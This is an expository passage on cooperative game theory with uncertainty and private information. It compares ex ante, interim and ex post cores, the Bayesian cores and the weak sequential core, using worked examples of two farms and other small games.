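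Granot's *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* shows that the prior nucleolus is unique if all the distribution functions are strictly increasing. The original farms do not meet this condition, since each alone earns either 6 or 0. A farm promised less than 6 has a probability of 1/2 of doing better alone, and a farm promised at least 6 has none. The farms cannot both get 6 out of 8, so the larger probability is always 1/2. The other is 0 if one farm gets at least 6, and 1/2 otherwise. The prior nucleolus therefore contains every promise that gives either farm between 6 and 8, but not the even split.

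The promises are later corrected. In Charnes and Granot's *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II*, the correction has to be acceptable to the players, while Granot's simpler rule keeps the ratios between the promises. In *The equal-surplus Shapley value for chance-constrained games on finite sample spaces*, Njoya, Moyouwou and Andjiga (2021) instead promise each player their Shapley value in the expected game and then share any surplus or shortfall equally.

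Suppose that person A could earn a sure 3 alone and person B nothing. The promises are then 5 and 2. If the project earns 10, splitting the extra 3 equally gives 6.5 and 3.5, while keeping the ratio gives about 7.1 and 2.9. If it earns 4, splitting the shortfall of 3 equally gives 3.5 and 0.5, while keeping the ratio gives about 2.9 and 1.1. Equal splitting can turn a positive promise into a loss, but keeping the ratio never does. For example, if A could earn 5 alone, the promises would be 6 and 1, and under equal splitting B would lose 0.5 when the project earns 4.

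To apply the equal-surplus value after the event, the players only need to know what they earned together, whereas the Shapley contract also depends on what every smaller coalition would have earned in that state. The two agree when only the grand coalition's worth varies. The farms' total never varies, so the equal-surplus value pays each farm 4 every year.

### The pre-nucleolus of contracts

The excess can also measure dissatisfaction with a contract that specifies each player's pay in every state. Grabisch and Lorenzini define the ex ante excess of a coalition as its valuation of what it could earn minus the sum of its members' valuations of their pay. With a common prior and risk-neutral players, this excess is V(S) − Σ E[c_i]. The ex ante pre-nucleolus contains the contracts that divide all the money in every state and minimise the excesses lexicographically, starting with the largest.

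The ordinary pre-nucleolus is unique. If two different divisions had equally good lists of excesses, the division halfway between them would have a better list, unless every coalition had the same excess under both. But a single player's excess is v({i}) − x_i, so equal excesses would mean equal pay for every player, making the two divisions the same. With contracts, a single player's excess fixes only their average pay, so two contracts can have identical excesses and still pay different amounts in each state.

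For the farms, the pre-nucleolus contains every contract that divides the total of 8 and pays each farm 4 on average. These include the even split, the Shapley contract and the bet that pays farm 1 either 100 or −92. The set is unbounded because such bets can be arbitrarily large.

To prove that the pre-nucleolus is never empty, Grabisch and Lorenzini use a contract that pays each player their pre-nucleolus share of the expected game in every state. This works for the farms, whose total is always 8, but not for the project, where payments of 3.5 each add up to 7 and the bad state yields only 4. Adding a share of the difference between actual and average earnings to each payment repairs the proof. The two people could then receive 5 each in the good state and 2 each in the bad one, with the same average.

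Uncertainty about the odds can make the pre-nucleolus unique again. If the farms share the belief function that leaves half of the probability mass undecided, the pair blocks any contract whose pay varies with the weather, so the pair's excess under such a contract is positive. Under a contract with sure payments, the pair's excess is zero. Because the farms are symmetric, the pre-nucleolus contains only the even split of sure payments.

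## Blocking when players hold private information: the interim core

In spring, farm 1 has read its forecast and farm 2 has not. Either farm can still leave the contract, and the two can still replace it with another. Each farm judges its options by what it knows, so a definition of blocking at this interim stage must specify what a coalition's members know when they decide to leave. This is difficult because players can learn something about the state from a proposal or a reply to one.

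### What consent reveals

The naive definition of blocking only updates each player's probabilities on their private information. A coalition S blocks a grand contract if, in some state, S has a feasible contract that every member strictly prefers when averaging payoffs over the states they cannot tell apart from the true one.

Suppose the farms have agreed on the even split. Farm 1 now proposes a contract that pays 5 to itself and 3 to farm 2 in a wet year, and 2 to itself and 6 to farm 2 in a dry one. Farm 2 does not know the weather, so it expects (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, which is more than the 4 it gets from the even split. In a wet year, farm 1 also prefers the new contract because it gets 5 instead of 4. By the naive definition, the pair blocks the even split in a wet year. But farm 1 would not want this contract in a dry year, when it would get 2 instead of 4. Farm 1 therefore agrees to the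 contract only in a wet year, when farm 2 would get 3, so farm 2 should refuse.

Ieong and Shoham reject the naive definition with an example of this kind. Only one of two players can tell two states apart. A new contract makes this informed player better off in state 1 but not in state 2. If both players want the new contract, the state must be 1, so the uninformed player should compare the two contracts in state 1 only. The uninformed player needs to know only which states the other can distinguish, not what the other has learned.

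### Eliminating states one by one

With more states, one player's refusal can lead another to refuse. If player 1 realises that player 2 would refuse the new contract in some state, player 1 can ignore that state, and the contract may then look worse to player 1 too. Ieong and Shoham turn this reasoning into a procedure for comparing an existing contract with a proposed one.

Suppose a player cannot tell certain states apart and cannot gain from the new contract there, whichever of those states the others accept it in. The player will refuse, so everyone can cross those states out. The same test is then repeated on the remaining states. Several members can also cross out a set of states together, but only if the set is common knowledge among them, meaning that they all know the true state is in the set, they all know that they all know it, and so on. The order of crossing out does not affect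 which states remain at the end. The coalition blocks if, in some remaining state, every member strictly prefers the new contract after averaging over the remaining states only.

The earlier example with two players and five states illustrates the procedure. Player 1 is risk-neutral and cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. Player 2 values a payoff at its average minus 0.2 times its variance and cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Both recognise state 5. The existing contract guarantees player 2 a payoff of 3, and player 2 never values working alone above 3. Player 1 expects 7, 2.2 or 4 under the contract, depending on which states player 1 considers possible, compared with 5, 2 or 3 from working alone. So neither player leaves alone, but the two together consider a new contract.

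| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Player 1, existing contract | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Player 1, new contract | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Player 2, existing contract | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 2, new contract | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3 |

Suppose the true state is 4. Player 1 knows only that it is 3 or 4 and expects (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.8)/0.5 = 2.28 from the new contract, a little more than 2.2. Player 2 knows the state and would get 3.2 instead of 3. The pair therefore blocks under the naive definition, but not after the elimination.

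| Step | Who refuses | State the refusing player would face | New payoff | Existing payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Player 1 | 2, since state 1 is out | 7.5 | 9 |
| 3 | Player 2 | 3, since state 2 is out | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Player 1 | 4, since state 3 is out | 2.8 | 3 |

Only state 5 remains, and there the two contracts pay the same, so the pair does not block. The order of the refusals matters. Player 2 would at first accept in states 2 and 3, because 4.5 and 2.5 at equal odds have an average of 3.5 and a variance of 1, which gives a value of 3.3. Player 2 refuses only after realising that player 1 would refuse in state 2, and player 1 would refuse there only because player 2 refuses in state 1. In state 4, player 2 is certain to gain from the new contract, but the deal fails because of a chain of refusals that starts in a state both players know has not occurred.

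The existing contract is in the interim core for the same reason that it is in the ex ante core. Both players would accept a new contract only if it raised each player's average payoff, here over the states where both accept it, and there isn't enough money to raise both.

### A test with pooled information

For risk-neutral players, nobody has to run the elimination for every possible contract. Ieong and Shoham show that a feasible grand contract is in the interim core exactly when, for every coalition S and every group I of states that its members could not tell apart even by combining all their information,

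Σ E[c_j | I] ≥ E[v_ω(S) | I], where the sum runs over the members j of S.

The test gives the coalition all its members' information, even though they haven't shared it, because the coalition can write a contract that reveals this information when everyone accepts it. Suppose that, in one pooled group, the coalition would earn more on average than its members receive under the existing contract. It can write a new contract that shares the gain in that group and pays every member less than the existing contract does in all other states. In any other state, at least one member knows that the state is outside the group, and refuses. If everyone accepts, they can all conclude that the state is inside the group. The contract's payments can depend on the state in this way because the players learn the state before they divide the money.

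The converse also holds. If all members gain in the states where they all accept, their total gain is positive on average, so it is positive in at least one pooled group.

Suppose only farm 1 sees the weather, and it receives a in a wet year and b in a dry one. Farm 1 can compare each year with what it would earn alone, so the test requires a ≥ 6 and b ≥ 0. Together the farms know the weather, and their contract has to share out the full 8 in each kind of year, so farm 2 receives 8 − a or 8 − b. Farm 2 can compare only averages, so its payoffs must average at least 3, which means a + b ≤ 10.

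The even split fails the interim test because farm 1 gets 4 in a wet year and could earn 6 alone. The contract that pays 7 to the farm with the good weather passes. So does a contract that pays 6 to farm 1 and 2 to farm 2 in a wet year, and 4 to each in a dry year. Under this contract farm 2 averages 3, the same as it expects alone. It could earn 6 by leaving in a dry year, but it does not know the weather in advance, and farm 1 has no reason to tell it. The contract fails the ex post test because farm 2 blocks it in a dry year once both farms know the weather.

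Before the forecast, the stable contracts formed an endless strip. The interim core is a triangle with corners at a = 6, b = 0; a = 10, b = 0; and a = 6, b = 4. The forecast restricts when farm 1 receives its money, but farm 1's average can still be anything from 3 to 5.

A coalition can also be stable because some of its members lack information. In a wet year, the two farms whose crops both thrive in wet years would earn 6 each apart, but only 8 in total together. If only one of them sees the forecast, the conditions are the same as above, so the same triangle of contracts is stable. If both see it, each demands 6 of the 8 in a wet year, so the interim core is empty.

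### Common knowledge or shared information

Economists had discussed interim blocking for thirty years before the elimination procedure appeared in 2008. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (Forges, Mertens and Vohra, 2002) points out that even the list of players is unclear at the interim stage, because each type of a player might count as a separate player, as in Selten's version of the lottery. Robert Wilson gave the first definitions in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (1978), which considers traders who own goods and have different information. It proposes two cores that differ in how much the members of a coalition tell each other.

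In the coarse core, coalition members share no private information. A coalition can object only on an event that is common knowledge among its members, and each member must expect to gain given any private information they could have within that event. In the fine core, members may share as much information as they like, so a coalition can object on any event they can identify by combining what they know.

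The smallest event that is common knowledge can be much larger than the event the players would know if they pooled their information. In the five-state example, player 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, player 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and player 1 cannot tell state 3 from state 4. The smallest event that is common knowledge in state 1 is therefore that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the players pooled their information, they would know the state exactly.

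When players are risk-neutral and can pay each other money, the fine core contains the same contracts as Ieong and Shoham's interim core, since both let a coalition use everything its members know. In the fine core, members tell each other what they know, while in the interim core they infer it from one another's consent.

*Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* (Dutta and Vohra, 2003) gives an example in which three players each own one unit of a good and there are three equally likely states, numbered 1 to 3 like the players. Each player knows whether the state has their number but cannot tell the other two states apart. In every state, one player gets 1.5 from each unit of the good and the others get 1. The players could agree to trade as follows.

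| State | Who knows it | Who gets 1.5 per unit | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Player 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Player 3 | Player 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A player who does not know the state is equally likely to get 2 units worth 1.5 each or nothing, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Keeping their own unit would give (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. For any pair, the only event that is common knowledge covers all three states, and no pair can make both members better off across all of them. The agreement is therefore in the coarse core.

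In state 1, however, players 1 and 3 receive only one unit between them although they own two. If player 1 tells player 3 the state, they can leave and split their two units, for example 1.2 and 0.8. The agreement is therefore not in the fine core.

Any pair that pools its information knows the state, because two players who each rule out their own state leave only the third. An agreement in the fine core must therefore give each pair at least two units in every state. There are only three units, so everyone must receive exactly one, which means no trade. But the three players together would object to that without sharing any information. They could use the agreement in the table and have the player who receives two units give a small bonus to the player who knows the state. Everyone would then expect more than without trade, so the fine core is empty.

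The agreement in the table works like insurance, because each player gives up the good in one state to get more of it when it is worth more to them. Before anyone learns anything, the agreement gives each player an expected utility of 4/3, compared with 7/6 without trade. This conflict concerned Wilson, who proposed limiting communication, or insider trading in a market, until the players pool their information for production.

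### When is a claim believable?

Dutta and Vohra think that both definitions allow too many objections. In the example above, player 3 has to take player 1's word that the state is 1. Player 1 would also want to claim this in state 2, where the agreement gives them nothing. If player 3 believed the claim in state 2, they would give up two units, worth 3 to them, for 0.8 units. Player 3 should therefore ignore the claim, and the objection fails unless somebody can check the state later.

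A variant with two equally useful goods shows the opposite problem. A player who knows the state owns half a unit of each good, and the others own one unit of the first good only. In state 1, the agreement again leaves player 3 with nothing. Player 1 offers player 3 half a unit of the second good for 0.6 units of the first, which would leave player 3 with 0.9 units and player 1 with 1.1 instead of 1. Player 1 could not make this trade in state 2, where he owns none of the second good, so the offer proves that the state is 1 and player 3 can accept it safely. This objection still does not count under the coarse core, because state 1 is not common knowledge between the two players.

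In the credible core of Dutta and Vohra, an objection counts only if the players who make a claim about their type want the new contract when the claim is true and would gain nothing by making it falsely. The credible core equals the coarse core in the example with one good and the fine core in the variant with two goods, in both cases with the requirement that players report truthfully. If the players can verify types, as Wilson assumed, every fine objection becomes credible, because the coalition can leave a member with nothing if their claim turns out to be false. The same device lets risk-neutral players pool their information just by accepting a contract.

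Whether a core can be empty also depends on these choices. According to Forges and Serrano, Wilson proved that the coarse core of an exchange economy is never empty and gave examples in which the fine core is. In other games the coarse core can be empty, as it is for the two wet-year farms that both see the forecast, because they earn less together than apart. Traders in an exchange economy avoid this problem because they can always copy what smaller groups would have done. Money can help keep the fine core from being empty. Dutta and Vohra show that if utility is linear in money, any agreement that no coalition would block in any state is also in the fine core. This result does not apply to the three players with one good, who had no money to compensate each other.

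Requiring truthful reports can make even the coarse core empty. Forges and colleagues show this with an economy in which the players can use both money and lotteries. *Interim Core Concepts for a Bayesian Pure Exchange Economy* proves that the coarse core with truthful reports is nonempty for economies in the private information case, but that a stricter interim core can still be empty in that case.

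Large economies give another reason to look for a definition between the coarse core and the fine core. When everyone has full information, the core of an exchange economy shrinks towards the outcomes of a competitive market as the number of traders grows. Forges and Serrano report that the coarse core generally does not shrink this far, while the fine core may be empty even where a market equilibrium exists.

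### How far players think about each other

The definitions so far assume a common prior. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007), which builds on papers with Craig Boutilier and Vangelis Markakis, drops this assumption for software agents that have to form teams without knowing each other's abilities. An arrangement specifies which coalitions form, what each coalition does and what share of its earnings each member receives. Players estimate a coalition's earnings from their own beliefs about the members' types, so two members of the same coalition can expect it to earn different amounts. Player i expects every player, including i, to receive their share of i's estimate of their coalition's earnings, even if the other players' estimates differ.

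Chalkiadakis defines three Bayesian cores, which differ in when a new coalition upsets an arrangement:

- In the weak Bayesian core, every member must expect to gain, by their own estimate.
- In the strict Bayesian core, one member must expect to gain and the others must expect not to lose, each by their own estimate.
- In the strong Bayesian core, one member must expect to gain and must believe that none of the others would lose. Only that member's estimates count.

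In one of the thesis's examples, players a and b form one team, where each expects 100, and players y and z form another, where each expects 200. All four could instead work together with shares of 10%, 10%, 40% and 40%. Player a thinks this larger team would earn 1500, b thinks 1000, and y and z think 500, so they would expect 150, 100, 200 and 200. Only a gains and nobody loses, so the two teams are in the weak core but not in the strict one. The difference exists only because shares come in steps of 10%. With shares of 9.7%, 10.1%, 40.1% and 40.1%, all four would expect to gain, and the two teams would not be in the weak core either. If players can divide money as finely as they like, the weak and strict cores are the same.

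The strong core can exclude outcomes that the weak and strict cores include, or the reverse. Suppose a carpenter and a painter each earn 100 alone, and both know this. The carpenter thinks they would earn 300 together, and the painter thinks they would earn 140. The carpenter expects an equal split to give each of them 150 and assumes the painter will agree, so working apart is not in the strong core. But the painter expects only 70 from that split and refuses. To expect a gain, the carpenter needs more than 33% of the joint earnings and the painter needs more than 71%. No split gives both of them enough, so working apart is in the weak and strict cores.

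Now suppose that both expect to earn 300 together, and each earns 100 alone but wrongly believes that the other earns 250 alone. An equal split would satisfy both, but neither expects the other to accept 150 instead of 250. Working apart is then in the strong core but not in the weak or strict core.

Ieong and Shoham compare these cores with their own by asking how much each player thinks about the others.

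| Core | Who has to favour the new coalition | What players consider about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strict Bayesian | All members, each by their own estimate | Nothing |
| Strong Bayesian | One member | The others' payoffs, as that member estimates them |
| Interim, after elimination | All members | What the others' consent reveals, what they infer from everyone's consent, and so on |

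The weak Bayesian core is therefore the naive definition with contracts limited to fixed shares. Under it, a player may accept an offer that the other side finds attractive only when the offer is bad for that player. Under the strong core, players consider what the others want but not what they might know. Ieong and Shoham conjecture that none of these cores generally contains another.

All three Bayesian cores can be empty. If everyone is certain of everyone else's type, the game is an ordinary one, and some ordinary games, such as the voting game, have an empty core. Chalkiadakis gives a system of polynomial equations and inequalities that has a solution exactly when the weak core is nonempty, but the number of variables doubles with each added player. One of the bargaining processes in the thesis leads to arrangements in the strong core.

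### Beliefs that match the others' willingness

In a more recent approach, *Cooperative Analysis of Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2023) leaves out how the members of a coalition talk to each other. Liu argues that each member ends up with some belief about the state however the conversation goes, so the theory should specify a belief for each member in every possible deviation. An arrangement is stable if, in every possible deviation, at least one member does not expect to gain.

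Without restrictions on beliefs, too many arrangements are stable, because sufficiently pessimistic beliefs can rule out almost any deviation. Liu therefore requires beliefs to be consistent with the others' willingness to take part. Under weak consistency, a player in a deviating coalition updates the prior by conditioning on their own type, the prevailing outcome, and the other members all being of types that would want the deviation.

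Suppose two players are considering a partnership. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, and each knows only their own type. Without the partnership, both get 0. The table gives the payoffs from forming it, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 is good | Player 2 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is good | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Player 1 is bad | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

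A good player 2 who believes that player 1 is equally likely to be good or bad expects a payoff of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 from the partnership, and refuses. But player 1 gains from the partnership only when good. Under weak consistency, player 2 must therefore take player 1's willingness as proof that player 1 is good, so player 2 expects a payoff of 1 and accepts. In the only stable arrangement, the partnership forms when both players are good. Drawing inferences from a player's consent makes a deal possible here, although it defeats farm 1's offer.

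Weak consistency is not enough if both players need reassurance. Suppose instead that each player gets 1 if both are good and −2 otherwise. A good player who thinks the other is equally likely to be good or bad expects −0.5 and refuses. Since no type of either player wants the partnership, neither player can learn from the other's willingness to join, and weak consistency allows these pessimistic beliefs. Staying apart is then stable even when both are good.

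Liu thinks that good players could get past this. Player 1 could say, "I am good, and if you are too, let us form a partnership", and player 2 could believe it, since a bad player 1 would lose by joining. Player 2 could say the same. Liu calls the sets of types that support such a deviation mutually reassuring. Each player gains from joining exactly when their own type is in their set, provided the others join exactly when their types are in theirs. In this game, each player's set contains only the good type. Strong consistency also requires a deviation with mutually reassuring sets to go ahead in some state, so the partnership forms when both players are good. Ieong and Shoham's elimination procedure gives the same result, since bad players always refuse and nobody has a reason to refuse in the one remaining state.

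Strong consistency can also rule out arrangements that would be stable if everyone knew the state. In another of Liu's examples, a partnership always gives one player 3 and the other −1, and both players' types determine who gets which. If both knew the types, the player due to get −1 would refuse in every state. But players who know only their own type expect (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and want to join, so staying apart is not stable. Liu proves that an arrangement that is stable in every state is also stable with some weakly consistent beliefs. With strongly consistent beliefs, this is guaranteed only under a further condition, for example that each state leads to a different outcome, which then reveals the state.

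In Liu's model, players also infer private information from the existing arrangement. In insurance, for example, if different types of customer choose different policies, their choices reveal their types, and rival insurers can then offer full cover priced for each type. Many relationships, such as marriages, also have no stage at which the partners could sign a contract before learning their private information.

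Suppose the farms keep the even split and farm 1 leaves in wet years. If farm 1 is still there in spring, farm 2 can conclude that the year will be dry. Farm 2 then leaves too, because it could earn 6 alone instead of 4, so the even split fails in both kinds of year. Under the contract that gives farm 1 a payoff of 6 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, farm 1 stays whatever the forecast, so farm 2 learns nothing from seeing farm 1 stay.

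## Why agreements stable ex ante can break later

Two risk-neutral farms would both sign the even split in winter. At harvest, the farm with the good weather receives 4 but could earn 6 alone, so it wants to leave. Both farms knew from the payoff table that these harvests were possible, but in winter each judged the split by its average payoff over both kinds of year. By harvest, only one kind is still possible.

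### The three cores for risk-neutral players

If all players are risk-neutral, a contract that no coalition would block in any state is also safe at the earlier stages. The proof only requires taking averages. Suppose a contract c is in the ex post core, so that for every coalition S and every state ω

Σ c_j(ω) ≥ v_ω(S), where the sum runs over the members j of S.

Let I be a group of states that the members of S could not tell apart even by combining all their information. Multiply the inequality for each state in I by π(ω)/π(I), the probability of ω given I, and add the results:

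Σ E[c_j | I] ≥ E[v_ω(S) | I].

This is the interim test for risk-neutral players, so c is in the interim core. Now multiply by π(I) and add over all the groups:

Σ E[c_j] ≥ V(S).

The expected-game theorem then implies that c is also in the ex ante core. Ieong and Shoham state this nesting as a corollary of their tests for the three cores.

The argument does not work in the other direction, because a gain in one state can offset a shortfall in another when payoffs are averaged. Under the even split, farm 1 receives 4 more than it could earn alone in a dry year and 2 less in a wet year, an average surplus of 1. Once farm 1 knows the year is wet, it would earn more alone.

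Let a be farm 1's pay in a wet year and b its pay in a dry year. On a graph of a against b, the ex post core is the square with a between 6 and 8 and b between 0 and 2. If only farm 1 reads the forecast, the interim core is a triangle that contains this square and lies inside the ex ante core, which is an infinite strip. The interim core depends on what the players know, and it equals the ex ante core if nobody has private information and the ex post core if every player knows the state.

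### Two risk-averse farms

The proof relies on tests that hold only for risk-neutral players. Suppose instead that payoffs cannot be negative and that each farm's utility is the average, over the two kinds of year, of the square root of its payoff. The table compares four arrangements that treat the farms alike. Its last column gives the sure payment a farm considers as good as each arrangement.

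| Arrangement | Farm with good weather gets | Other farm gets | Utility of each farm | Equivalent sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 6 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| Even split | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Each farm gets its harvest plus half the gain | 7 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.32 |
| The farm with bad weather gets the whole gain | 6 | 2 | 1.93 | 3.73 |

The ex ante core now contains only contracts that pay each farm the same amount in both kinds of year. Because the farms share 8 either way, if one farm's pay varies, so does the other's. The pair could then switch to paying each farm its average every year, which both would prefer. Working alone is worth as much to a farm as a sure 1.5, so each farm must receive at least that much. The ex ante core is therefore the set of constant splits that give farm 1 between 1.5 and 6.5 and farm 2 the rest. The pair cannot improve on these, because a risk-averse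 farm would give up a sure payment only for a higher average, and the two averages cannot both rise when the total is always 8.

The ex post core is the same square as before, because attitudes to risk no longer matter once the weather is known. Every contract in it pays farm 1 at least 6 in a wet year and at most 2 in a dry one. Farm 1's pay therefore varies by at least 4, and the pair blocks every such contract in winter, so the ex ante and ex post cores have no contract in common.

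A single risk-averse player can also break the nesting. Ieong and Shoham remark that it fails in their example with two players and five states, where player 2 dislikes variance. They do not give a contract that shows this, but the following one does. Player 2 receives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 in the five states, and player 1 receives the rest, which is 4, 9, 1, 3 and 3. At the interim stage, neither player can do better alone, and the pair cannot improve on the contract because player 2 faces no risk within any group of states that player 2 cannot tell apart. Ex ante, player 2 values this pay at about 3.04 and player 1 expects 3.9. Both would prefer a contract that pays player 2 a sure 3.07 and leaves player 1 with an average of 3.93, so the pair blocks. The original contract is therefore in the interim core but not in the ex ante core. The ex post core of this example is empty, since in state 1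 the players earn 5 + 2 = 7 apart and only 6 together.

The even split fully insures both farms against the weather. It requires each farm to make a binding promise in winter to give up 2 at harvest if its own crop does well.

### Immediate and delayed commitment

Harsanyi distinguishes immediate from delayed commitment by whether players can make such promises before they know their types. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), he argues that Bayesian games have delayed commitment. Their normal form, the standard table of plans and payoffs, however, always assumes immediate commitment.

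In the normal form of a Bayesian game, a player chooses one plan that specifies what each of their types would do, and the plan's payoff is averaged over those types. Harsanyi pointed out in the first part of the series that this seems to let players choose a plan before they learn their own type, which he calls unrealistic. Selten's version of the game avoids the problem because its players are the types themselves.

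The averaging is harmless when players act alone, but it can mislead in cooperative games. Harsanyi showed this with a two-person numerical example and concluded that the normal form is often a "highly unsatisfactory representation". He recommended other representations, such as the semi-normal form, which lists a separate expected payoff for each type.

The risk-averse farms illustrate the difference. Suppose farm 1 already has its forecast when the farms bargain. In the normal form, farm 1 gets a utility of 2 from the even split and 1.22 from working alone, so it appears to want the split. The semi-normal form lists two types of farm 1, one for each forecast. The type that expects a wet year refuses the split because it would get √6, or about 2.45, by working alone. The type that expects a dry year accepts because it would get nothing alone. The 1.22 is an average over the two types, and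 neither type holds the beliefs used to compute it.

Harsanyi's argument is strongest for players like the carpenter, whose type is their own skill. The farms can sign before any forecast, so their problem is whether anyone can enforce the contract at harvest. In a 2010 version of their paper, Habis and Herings write that enforcement may be impossible because an outside court may be unable to verify which state occurred.

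### Credible deviations

Habis and Herings assume that players can talk before the state is known but cannot yet make binding agreements. Once they know the state, they can make binding agreements, as in any ordinary cooperative game. An agreement made before the state is known therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody will want to break it later. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, a concept from non-cooperative theory, applies the same idea to players who can discuss their strategies but cannot commit to them.

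A coalition that abandons an agreement faces the same difficulty as the players who made it, because its own members may later break the new one. Habis and Herings therefore count only credible deviations, which they define by the size of the coalition:

- A deviation by a single player is always credible.
- A deviation by a larger coalition, made once the state is known, is credible if no smaller coalition inside it has a credible deviation from the new agreement in that state.
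- A deviation by a larger coalition, made before the state is known, is credible if no smaller coalition inside it has a credible deviation from the new agreement, either at once or in any later state.

Suppose the farms have agreed to pay 7 to the farm with the good weather and 1 to the other. In winter both would prefer the even split. But in a wet year farm 1 would leave the even split to earn 6 alone, so a joint switch to it is not credible. A switch to a contract that pays 6 to the farm with the good weather and 2 to the other is credible, because the farm with the good weather would receive as much as it could earn alone.

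Debraj Ray showed in 1989 that the requirement changes nothing in an ordinary game with a single known state. If a smaller coalition can upset a deviation, each of its members gets more than the deviation offered, which was already more than the original agreement paid, so the smaller coalition could have upset the original agreement directly. This reasoning fails when there are several states. Farm 1 would leave the even split in a wet year, but not the contract that pays it 7 in that year.

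### The weak sequential core

The weak sequential core is the set of feasible agreements from which no coalition ever has a credible deviation. Habis and Herings prove that an agreement x belongs to it exactly when two conditions hold:

- In every state, x is in the core of that state's game.
- No coalition can choose, for each state, a division in the core of the game among its own members, such that all the members prefer these divisions to x before the state is known.

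The first condition is necessary because, if any coalition can do better in some state, either that coalition or a smaller one inside it has a credible deviation. The second is also necessary. Suppose a coalition finds divisions of the kind described. No smaller coalition can upset them once the state is known, so they can fail only if a smaller coalition deviates before then. Its members would gain even more, and their deviation would also be credible against x.

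To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Habis and Herings suppose that a coalition has a credible deviation before the state is known. Among the credible deviations at least as good for every member, they choose the one with the highest total utility. It must lie in the core of the coalition's own game in every state, since otherwise the coalition could improve it further. Such a deviation violates the second condition. A highest total exists because every member of a coalition with two or more players must receive at least what they could earn alone in each state. This minimum also rules out the huge bets on the weather that made the ex ante core unbounded.

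If players are risk-neutral, any agreement in the ex post core is also stable ex ante. In each state, such an agreement gives every coalition at least as much as it could divide among its own members, so the members cannot all raise their expected payoffs by leaving.

The risk-averse farms rule out more contracts. Any contract in the square pays farm 1 more in a wet year than in a dry one, so farm 1 would trade some wet-year money for dry-year money. Farm 2 wants the opposite trade. Both gain from the swap until one of them receives only 6 in its good year. The weak sequential core therefore contains the contracts that pay one farm exactly 6 in its good year and the other between 6 and 8 in its own. The only one that treats the farms alike pays each farm 6 in its good year and 2 in its bad year.

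This contract gives each farm a utility of about 1.93, the same as a sure 3.73. The even split is worth a sure 4 but needs a binding promise, so each farm loses the equivalent of about 0.27 a year because the farms cannot commit. In the similar example by Habis and Herings, where cooperation adds nothing, the players get no insurance in the weak sequential core. The farms keep most of their insurance because the 2 they gain by cooperating can go to whichever farm had the bad year.

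Partial commitment recovers much of the loss. Suppose each farm puts down a deposit of 1 in winter and loses it if it leaves the agreement. The farm with the good weather will then accept 5, and the other receives 3. Each farm values this contract as much as a certain payoff of 3.94, so a deposit of 1 recovers about three quarters of the 0.27 loss. A deposit of 2 is enough to sustain the even split.

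Kranich, Perea and Peters introduced the weak sequential core in 2005 for sequences of games without uncertainty. Under their definition, a counter-deviation could defeat a deviation without being credible itself. Habis and Herings (2010), in *A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games*, changed the definition so that the result characterising the weak sequential core holds.

### When no agreement enforces itself

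The weak sequential core can be empty even when every state's game has a nonempty core. Habis and Herings give an example with three risk-averse players and two equally likely states.

| Coalition | Worth in state 1 | Worth in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Player 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Player 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 140 | 140 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 20 | 140 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 140 | 20 |
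| All three | 150 | 150 |

In state 1, players 1 and 2 can earn 140 together, which leaves at most 10 of the 150 for player 3. Players 2 and 3 can also earn 140, which leaves at most 10 for player 1. Players 1 and 3 must get at least 20 together, so each gets exactly 10 and player 2 gets 130. In state 2, players 1 and 2 swap roles. The only agreement that passes the first condition therefore pays each of them 130 in one state and 10 in the other. Before the state is known, they would rather leave together and take 70 each in both states. Neither can earn more than 50 alone, so their deviation is credible and the weak sequential core is empty.

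This deviation is less secure than the definition suggests. In state 1, player 2 receives 70 from the partnership with player 1, and player 3 earns 10 alone. Players 2 and 3 could earn 140 together, so player 3 could offer player 2 a payment of 100 and keep 40. The definition leaves out this offer because it covers only smaller coalitions inside the one that left, which does not include player 3.

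If the game in every state is convex, the weak sequential core is never empty. The proof uses one order of arrival for all states and pays each player what they add on arrival in the state that occurs. Any coalition that might deviate has a member who arrived last. In each state, a core division of the coalition's own game gives this member at most what they add to the rest of the coalition. By convexity, they added at least as much on arrival, because the rest of the coalition had already arrived. This member therefore cannot gain in any state, so the coalition does not deviate.

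The proof never uses the players' attitudes to risk, so the result also holds for risk-loving players, although the ex ante core can then be empty. If farm 1 arrives first, it gets 6 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while farm 2 gets 2 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one. This contract is at one end of the farms' weak sequential core, and the reverse order of arrival gives the other end. The contract that pays 6 to the farm with the good year and 2 to the other would need the order to change with the weather, so that the farm paid 6 arrives first. Habis and Herings also use a counterexample with five players and six states to show that convexity cannot be relaxed to exactness, which requires only that, for each coalition, some core division pays it exactly its worth.

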